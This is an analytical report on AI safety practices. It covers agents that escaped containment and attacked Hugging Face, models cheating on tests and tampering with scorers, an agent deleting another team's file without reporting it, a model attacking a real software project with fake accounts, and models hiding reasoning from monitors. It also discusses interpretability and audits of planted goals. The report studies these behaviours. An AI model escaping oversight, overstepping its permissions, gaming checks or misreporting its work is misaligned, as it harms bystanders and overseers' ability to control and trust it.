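OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and blocked ExploitGym. It has since put several independent barriers between risky work and the internet, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough for a model to get online. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. New training tasks reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teach them to distrust instructions from agents not authorised to give them. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

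These changes address most of what went wrong, but some were still under development when OpenAI described them in August, including a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered an alert. Stronger barriers also may not hold for long, because the agents in July got out through software flaws that nobody knew about, and more capable models will probably find more of them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

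Other developers have had similar problems. Amodei acknowledges less severe incidents at Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in October that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during one of its tests. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every such incident and trace the worst ones back to the training that produced them. An unhurried developer would do this routinely, because a fault in one model's training may well carry over to the next model.

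### Penalties that hide misbehaviour

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing down what it is doing, and a mistake in training can undermine this. For example, a developer might mean to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning.

Suppose a model writes that it could copy the expected answer instead of working it out, and then copies it. If training penalizes the copying, the model can avoid the penalty only by working out the answer, but if training penalizes the written sentence, the model can also avoid the penalty by copying without saying so, which may be much easier to learn.

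Anyone counting only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would then think the training was a success, while the model was becoming harder to supervise. An unhurried developer could make this mistake too, but would have a better chance of catching it early if it first tried each new penalty in a short run and compared the model's actions with what the model wrote before starting the long run.

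### What developers require before internal use

Developers have far more detailed rules for releasing a model than for using it themselves, though this is changing.

OpenAI has gone furthest since the summer. It now plans alignment evaluations like the one for Astra throughout a model's life, including for models that it will never release or will use only to train others. For models in Astra's class, monitors must also cover training, evaluation and all work in which the model uses tools. OpenAI is introducing thresholds during reinforcement learning for when to contain a problem at once, correct it during the run or leave it until the next run. It has not said where those thresholds lie. Leaving a problem until the next run could be reasonable for small faults, but an unhurried developer would be less willing to finish training a model that it knew was learning something bad.

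Anthropic has the most ambitious plan for logging. Its "eyes on everything" goal is to have AI systems search the logs of all critical development work for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution. This is very close to what an unhurried developer would want. But the company describes its roadmap goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of them: launching its ambitious security projects and producing an internal report on data retention.

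Anthropic's policy is weaker on internal use. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but staff may use the model in the meantime. OpenAI's agents went from administrator access to the end of the attack on Hugging Face in only 17 days. The comparison is a little unfair, because 30 days is a deadline for publication and Anthropic may well study the model sooner. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has to approve relevant deployment decisions, and the newer 14-day wait delays a new model's use in AI research. Still, the policy does not specify a test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

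Google DeepMind comes closest to applying one standard to both public and internal use. In September 2025, it revised its Frontier Safety Framework to extend safety case reviews from public launches to large internal deployments. The extension applies only to models that reach the framework's thresholds for AI research, so a smaller experiment with a new prototype could fall outside it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even if the model is trying to get round them.

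Better rules about internal use might not have stopped the July attack, because the research model was undergoing a test and not doing the company's work. A developer therefore has to supervise the tests meant to show whether a model is safe enough to use.

### Whether haste was to blame

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary, the kind of mistake that companies with no competitors make too. Agents that should have been separate shared credentials, monitors didn't cover an obviously risky evaluation, and one group of staff knew something that another group needed to know.

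Immature science explains some of the rest. Nobody knows how to train a model so that it never cheats, and few people expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves in this way. But staff had already seen the agents use a message board and reach the internet in May, and stopping to investigate did not require any new science.

The post-mortems contain no direct evidence of haste. OpenAI blames weak escalation and doesn't mention short staffing or deadlines, or explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. METR couldn't explain this either, because OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside the agreed scope of the investigation. The research model had no release date to meet, which counts against the simplest explanation, that staff ignored the warnings to get a product out on time.

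Some indirect evidence comes from OpenAI, which resumed cyber evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure. That left little time to study their behaviour. After the attack became public, OpenAI moved staff to security and accepted what it calls "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It could evidently have provided more supervision earlier. But before July it may have underestimated the danger or preferred to use the computing power for research. Either could also have happened at a company with no competitors.

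Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a better case that speed mattered. Hammond argues that slower human work used to leave a gap between models, in which researchers could study new abilities and strengthen their infrastructure, and that capabilities have begun to advance too quickly for this process to keep up. OpenAI's account fits that description. The company had designed its controls around the threat as it then understood it, and its models had become able to defeat them. A developer that waited 14 months between frontier models would have had longer to notice the mismatch. Hammond also thinks that companies feel trapped in a race, which would make it harder for any of them to leave such a gap.

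Organisational failure is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the pace of development probably made it worse. It is harder to tell how much of that pace was due to pressure from rivals. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its procedures had affected its response. To settle the question, the reviewers would need to find out what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and what they thought would happen if they stopped the run.

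## Testing before release

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Much of what a developer knows about a new model before release comes from tests. An unhurried developer would spend about three months on them, while outside testers have recently had days or weeks. More time would help a lot, though some problems with testing would remain even if developers had years.

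### What testers do

Testers try to find out the most a model can do. If a model fails to break into a computer, it may lack the skill, or it may have refused or had poor tools. So testers switch off the safeguards, train the model not to refuse, give it good software and let it try many times. This process, called elicitation, can miss abilities that others find later, because a criminal group or a foreign government could work on the same model for much longer.

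Developers need to check successes too, because counting passes without reading the attempts can leave them badly wrong about what a model can do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest successes. Two earlier audits had found far less cheating, in 0.3% of all logs in one and 3.4% of successful attempts in the other. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating, but the strictest warning increased it in four of the 22.

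Other tests examine what a model tends to do. Testers put it in a situation where breaking a rule would help, then watch what it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has developed for such tests. Testers can't just ask the model what it did, because it may not admit to breaking a rule. In July 2026, AISI compared five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, and all five broke the rules at least once. They did not always admit it when researchers asked, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

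Testers also attack the safeguards. The security company Gray Swan held a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages meant to break the safeguards of 26 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of the messages worked. The most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, failed against 0.3% of the messages it received. If each attempt on that model had an independent 0.3% chance of working, someone who tried a thousand times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice skill matters a lot, since only 1,179 of the participants broke any model. A developer therefore needs talented attackers and has to give them time to learn how the model responds.

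If customers will leave an agent to work for a week, testers have to run it for a week too. Extra computers let them run more copies at once but don't shorten any single task. In July, OpenAI's agents built their new message board on the 8th and began attacking Hugging Face on the 11th, so a three-day test might have ended just before the attack.

Trials with human participants are the slowest tests. To learn whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, researchers randomly assign some novices to use the model and the rest to use only ordinary resources, then compare how many in each group succeed. Suppose 10% would succeed without the model and 20% with it. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Recruiting and supervising 400 people in a laboratory takes months, longer than the recent interval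 between frontier models.

### Why rare failures need so many trials

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a model this bad would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p*.

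| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

If the model fails once during testing, the last figure rises to about 474,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a model that handled ten million tasks a day would fail a hundred times a day.

If each trial of a short task cost a dollar to run and check, 300,000 trials would cost $300,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Long agent tasks are much more expensive to check. METR spent roughly $300 per transcript on its investigation of the July attack, and at that price 300,000 transcripts would cost $90 million. Routine checks should cost less, but even a developer with no rivals could decide against running that many on every model to save money.

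The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

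Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Correlated trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If groups of 256 had a correlation of 0.1, 300,000 trials would be worth roughly 11,300 independent ones, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 3,800 rather than 1 in 100,000.

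Even independent trials reveal little if they don't resemble real use. If one real task in 10,000 is impossible to do as instructed, and the model cheats on a tenth of those, then it cheats on 1 real task in 100,000. A random sample of 300,000 real tasks would contain about 30 impossible ones, and the model would cheat on about three of them. But testers often remove impossible tasks from their test sets, for good reasons, and they could then run millions of trials without ever seeing the model cheat in this way.

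In this example, testers who suspected that impossible tasks were the problem could write 30 of them and learn about as much as from the 300,000 random ones. OpenAI now has a test of this kind, which gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model of that name by the Italian company noze, describes the test as a product of the Hugging Face incident.

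Nobody has a reliable way to think of the right situation to test before it causes an accident. Immature science is therefore the main cause of this gap, but slower releases would help. A developer that let a few customers use each model for months could collect the unusual situations that arise and build tests from them before training the next model.

### How long testers get

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4. Some of that time was spent training the model to behave better rather than testing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations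 more efficient, partly by automating them.

Developers publish far more about their results than about how long the tests took, so most recent dates come from outsiders.

| Model | Who did the work | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | OpenAI and outside experts | 6 months |
| OpenAI's latest models in April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 3 days |
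| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days |

The figure for Apollo comes from the blog of MindStudio, a software company. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers a whole programme while the last two each cover a single outside tester. OpenAI also tested Astra itself. It cites internal and external attacks as evidence that new training techniques made Astra's safeguards much harder to get round than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, none of the recent figures is close to three months.

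When testing time is short, testers may find a flaw but have no time to check the fix. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards for almost any request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that outside attackers confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI could not properly test the final configuration. SecureBio was able to test the corrected versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so OpenAI can arrange such retests and still compete. An unhurried developer would not release a model until the people who found the jailbreak had tested the fix.

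Anthropic, Google and xAI are harder to compare because they publish little about timing. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, and xAI published the one for Grok 4 about six weeks after launch. Until then, customers used the models without knowing what the developers had found, though a late model card doesn't prove that the tests were late.

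Race pressure probably explains more of this gap than of most others. Testers know how to use more time, and OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 in 2022, when it was well ahead. The Financial Times' sources attributed the shorter testing since then to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. Even this explanation is uncertain, because OpenAI earned very little from its models while it was testing GPT-4, so a long wait cost it less whatever its rivals were doing. People inside and outside the companies still disagree about the motive. Researchers interviewed for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said the leading companies were too focused on racing. Employees interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which executives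 could also do in a monopoly.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, could undermine even a very long test. Researchers can measure it by showing a model records of tests and real use, and asking how likely each is to be a test. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen record of real use about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

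That model is now old, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. An accident at AISI provided more recent evidence on both points.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI gave several models two hacking challenges in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did then, and had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. It found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 runs, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI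 knows of no harm to anyone.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, and at first could not say whether the agent had understood that its actions were real. If Mythos 5 believed it was attacking a fictional person, it showed poor judgement about what was real, but the problem is much worse if it would have attacked even knowing the person was real.

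AISI (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation and ran it with variations. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's justifications for this invalid, and reports that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

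The replays have an unavoidable weakness. The people in them were simulated, so a model that doubted AISI's statement that the target was real would have been right. But doubt alone doesn't explain why the same model wrote that the attack would do real harm. Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea of a simulation as an excuse, at least some of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that none of it is real.

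AISI also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the drop in attacks. Either would produce the same result in the replay, so more replays like it would not settle the question. Testers would need a scenario that the newer models can't distinguish from real work, or evidence from the models' internals.

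A model may also behave differently if it thinks someone is monitoring it. MindStudio reports that in some of OpenAI's security tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote less of its reasoning, or none, when it believed it was being monitored. A monitor that watched the model's actions still caught every successful attempt in that experiment. Sources told Mills that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. If so, testers will be less and less able to rely on models saying they think they are being tested, which is the most convenient sign of evaluation awareness.

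The accident at AISI was an organisational failure that could also have happened at an unhurried developer. Race pressure did not directly cause it. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it ran the test nearly seven weeks after Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5, so it had no launch to meet. It also had clear warnings. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and AISI published its comparison of cheating, which described a model that reached outside services from a faulty task and set off a security alert. AISI tightened its security after that alert, but four days after publishing the study it was again running dangerous tests with open internet access.

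AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its tests. This makes them safer but could also make them less like real use, and so easier for a model to recognise. Nobody knows how to make a test both perfectly realistic and perfectly contained, so the main obstacle here is a lack of scientific knowledge. Anthropic expects the problem to get worse and warns in its policy that models "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

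In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It released those models at the start of September and published its investigation of Mythos 5 seven weeks later. Anthropic may have known most of the investigation's results by the time of the release, and METR's outside tests were consistent with its overall assessment. An unhurried developer would still have finished explaining the last model's behaviour before releasing the next.

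### Different cheating rates in the same race

Gray Swan launched its public tracker at the start of December. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. Each model is run through 25 scenarios several times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

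| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each score is an average across 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this could plausibly explain scores ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%.

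All these companies are in the same race, so the race alone can't explain the differences between them, though it could affect some more than others. In the race model, the follower has to cut safety further than the leader to win, and a company like xAI may feel it is further behind. That doesn't explain the variation among Google's own models, which range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

The models differ in age, size, price and the tasks they are trained on, as well as in how much care their developers took. No company is best at everything. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

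Rankings also change with the test and the model. In AISI's July comparison, OpenAI's models cheated more often than Anthropic's. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Mythos Preview cheated least in that study, but the later Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the replays of the July incident. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. According to The Decoder, AISI also warns that the same rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable and their methods become harder to detect.

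Ratings of whole companies obscure these differences. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has experts grade AI developers' safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These grades are a year old and depend largely on policies and published information, so they don't predict how a particular model will behave. They still support the same conclusion about the race, because companies under similar pressure got quite different grades.

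AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is. OpenAI's recent record fits this. In its test with hard and impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted scope 48.2% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to noze. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, while competing as hard as ever. It could probably have reduced cheating earlier, so priorities and organisation seem to explain the delay better than a lack of time or knowledge.

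The zero may overstate Astra's honesty, though. OpenAI built the test around a famous incident, and Astra may have learned to recognise that sort of trap without becoming more honest elsewhere. Gray Swan's low scores for OpenAI's newer models suggest that some of the improvement is real. A stronger check would use traps unlike anything in the models' training, and testers would need to invent new ones for each model.

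## Looking inside the model before going further

Testers wouldn't have to keep inventing traps if they could read a model's aims from its internal computations. The field of interpretability tries to do this. The unhurried calendar sets aside two months for this work, and the developer goes no further if it finds evidence of hidden aims or important behaviour that nobody can explain.

To turn that into a gate, the developer would write four things down before training:

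- a precise question, such as whether the model pursues a goal that it conceals;
- a method with known error rates, both for the flaws it misses and for its false alarms;
- a pass mark;
- what happens if the model fails, for example that training goes back to an earlier checkpoint and stays there until somebody has found the cause.

A developer could settle most of this in an afternoon, but not the error rates.

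### Tools for reading a model

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. A developer can record all these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

The simplest tool is a probe. To build one for deception, researchers collect passages in which the model is honest and others in which it deceives, record an activation **h** for each, and find the weights **w** that best separate the two groups. For any new activation the probe computes

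score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. This is cheap enough to run on everything a model writes. But a probe can only look for things that researchers have examples of, and if most of the deceptive examples happen to be about money, it may turn into a detector of talk about money. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective.

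Sparse autoencoders can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. A model packs in more concepts than it has neurons, so most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a huge dictionary:

**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Each **d** is the direction of one concept, or feature, and nearly all the *f* values are zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation badly and for using many entries at once. Another AI then names each feature after reading the passages that activate it. According to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the dictionary held at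 most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, maps of this kind generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection, and researchers gave up hope of a single master technique.

A newer tool describes a model's activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions are far easier to read than a list of features. However, training rewards a description for helping the second copy, which isn't quite the same as being true, so the researchers confirmed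 their findings with other methods.

Circuit tracing shows how some features in a model activate others. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. If researchers replace the Texas feature with one for California partway through and the answer changes to Sacramento, they have good evidence that the model takes those steps. When Amodei wrote about this work, Anthropic had traced a few circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

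Researchers use steering to test whether a feature causes a behavior. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs (**h** + *α***v**) and watch what changes. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. It is more useful to turn down a model's representation of being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

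Steering a feature can also have effects that few people would guess from its name. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of methods in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that turning up positive emotions made that model take more destructive actions, while turning up negative emotions made it take fewer.

### Audits of models with planted goals

To learn how well such tools work, researchers need a model with a known flaw. So one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

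Anthropic published the best-known exercise of this kind in March 2025. The model's hidden goal was to please the automated grader used in its training, including by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Four teams looked for the goal, and all found it except the one that could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its weights and training data. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The training data also helped greatly, because Anthropic had planted the goal partly by training the model on documents that described the grader's mistakes, whereas a goal that arose by accident would leave no such documents.

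Three out of four is a weak basis for estimating a detection rate. Even if the teams had been a random sample with equal access, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so we can't tell from this result how often they would find other flaws.

Anthropic later gave the problem to an AI auditor. In July 2025 the company reported that the auditor identified the planted goal in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings from many separate investigations.

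The tools have improved since then. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI auditors with natural language autoencoders did better than those without on a newer benchmark, which requires them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Some succeeded even without the model's training data. This is progress, because access to that data made the first exercise easier than a real audit.

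### What a pass would be worth

Suppose that 5% of new models have a serious hidden flaw, and that a gate detects 90% of these flaws and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. On average, the gate stops 45 of the flawed models and 47.5 of the sound ones. Of the 907.5 models that pass, 5 are flawed, so a model that passes has about a 0.55% chance of having a serious hidden flaw.

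In general, if *p* is the share of models with a flaw, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate,

risk after a pass = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

| Flaws the gate detects | Risk after a pass | Chance that a model that fails is really flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.06% | 51% |
| 90% | 0.55% | 49% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 13% | 4.6% | 12% |

At the AI auditor's original 13% success rate, a pass would barely reduce the risk, from 5% to 4.6%. At 50%, a pass would nearly halve the risk, which is useful but hardly enough for a developer that thinks the flaw could be catastrophic.

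The last column shows that about half of all alarms are false even with a 90% detection rate, so staff at a company in a hurry who want to release a model can always reasonably suspect that an alarm is false. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what happens after a model fails the test. If the developer can make small changes and retest, and the changes never remove the flaw, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests (1 − 0.9⁵). That chance could be higher if the developer trains the model against the detector, because the model may then learn to have the same aim in a form the detector misses.

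A second method would help if it made different mistakes. If two independent checks each caught half of all flaws and had a 5% false alarm rate, passing both would leave a risk of about 1.4%, compared with 2.7% after passing one. Interpretability could therefore be useful even if it were no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as it didn't fail on the same models.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones. To know what share of frontier models have a serious hidden flaw, researchers would need the detector that the gate lacks. To measure false alarms, they would need models they knew to be sound. They can measure detection rates with flaws they plant, but a flaw added in a short burst of training may be much easier to find than one that formed over months. One commenter on Nanda's essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* similarly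 argues that asking a research model about its goals may work better than asking a real product, because companies train their public models hard to come across as friendly and nobody does this to research models. Any measured rate would also come from last year's models, which new ones may not resemble.

### Amodei's scan and Nanda's doubts

Amodei wrote in his April 2025 essay that he wanted something like a medical scan for models, highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei would "bet strongly" only on having a sophisticated and reliable scan within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

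In a reply inspired partly by that essay, Nanda (2025) grants that it should be harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal processes than its answers, but argues that people who see the flaws in behavioural tests often forget to look for equally deep ones in interpretability. Nanda's main reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare the results with, and it is very hard to prove that deception is absent, since it could always be in the part of the model that remains unexplained. According to another commenter, the best explanations cover only 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain.

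The two positions are closer than they look. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is talking about superintelligence. A detector that found 90% of the flaws in today's models would arguably meet Anthropic's goal but fall far short of his standard. He also thinks any set of safeguards should include interpretability, because it can catch things that other methods miss. He and Amodei disagree more about its importance. Amodei expected it to be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, while Nanda ranked it below easier options such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

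Nanda has since become more pessimistic about the original ambition. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises him as thinking the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". By December 2025 Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was choosing work it could check on current models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December, explains that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of how models work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and tracing bad behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic science.

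The 2027 goal is due in four weeks or in thirteen months, depending on whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of the year. Nobody has published anything close to a reliable detector for most problems, so Nanda's forecast has held up better so far. But the tools are now good enough for Anthropic to use them in real investigations, including its inquiry into the UK AI Security Institute incident.

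### What developers do with internal evidence

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for thoughts the model wasn't writing down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not mention it. An audit based only on the model's answers and written reasoning would have missed these cases.

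The system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. This counts against the most reassuring explanation, that the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

Anthropic released the model anyway. It judged Mythos 5 roughly as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models, which is a reasonable argument about how much risk the release added. But seven weeks later the same model attacked a real software project in the institute's test. Before giving the model to anyone, an unhurried developer would have wanted to know why it did things it apparently recognised as wrong.

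Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It also warns that the models might have stronger covert abilities, or be more aware of tests, than Anthropic believes. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but the conclusion is a judgement about their combined weight, and no single internal finding decides it.

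Under Anthropic's policy, too, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold a model back because of something found in its internals, but no specific finding would require them to.

OpenAI has promised something closer to a gate, though it covers monitoring in general. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't say what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the next model is to it.

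### Reading the chain of thought instead

In practice, developers rely mostly on the reasoning a model writes down. This works partly because a model can do only so much thinking in a single pass through its layers, so on hard tasks it has to write out intermediate steps. It also works because, if training rewards only the final result, the model gains nothing by hiding its reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to train the chain of thought to look nice.

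Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the UK AI Security Institute signed the paper. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers. For example, a model that fails a test on purpose may look exactly like one that can't do the task, unless it writes down that it is failing deliberately.

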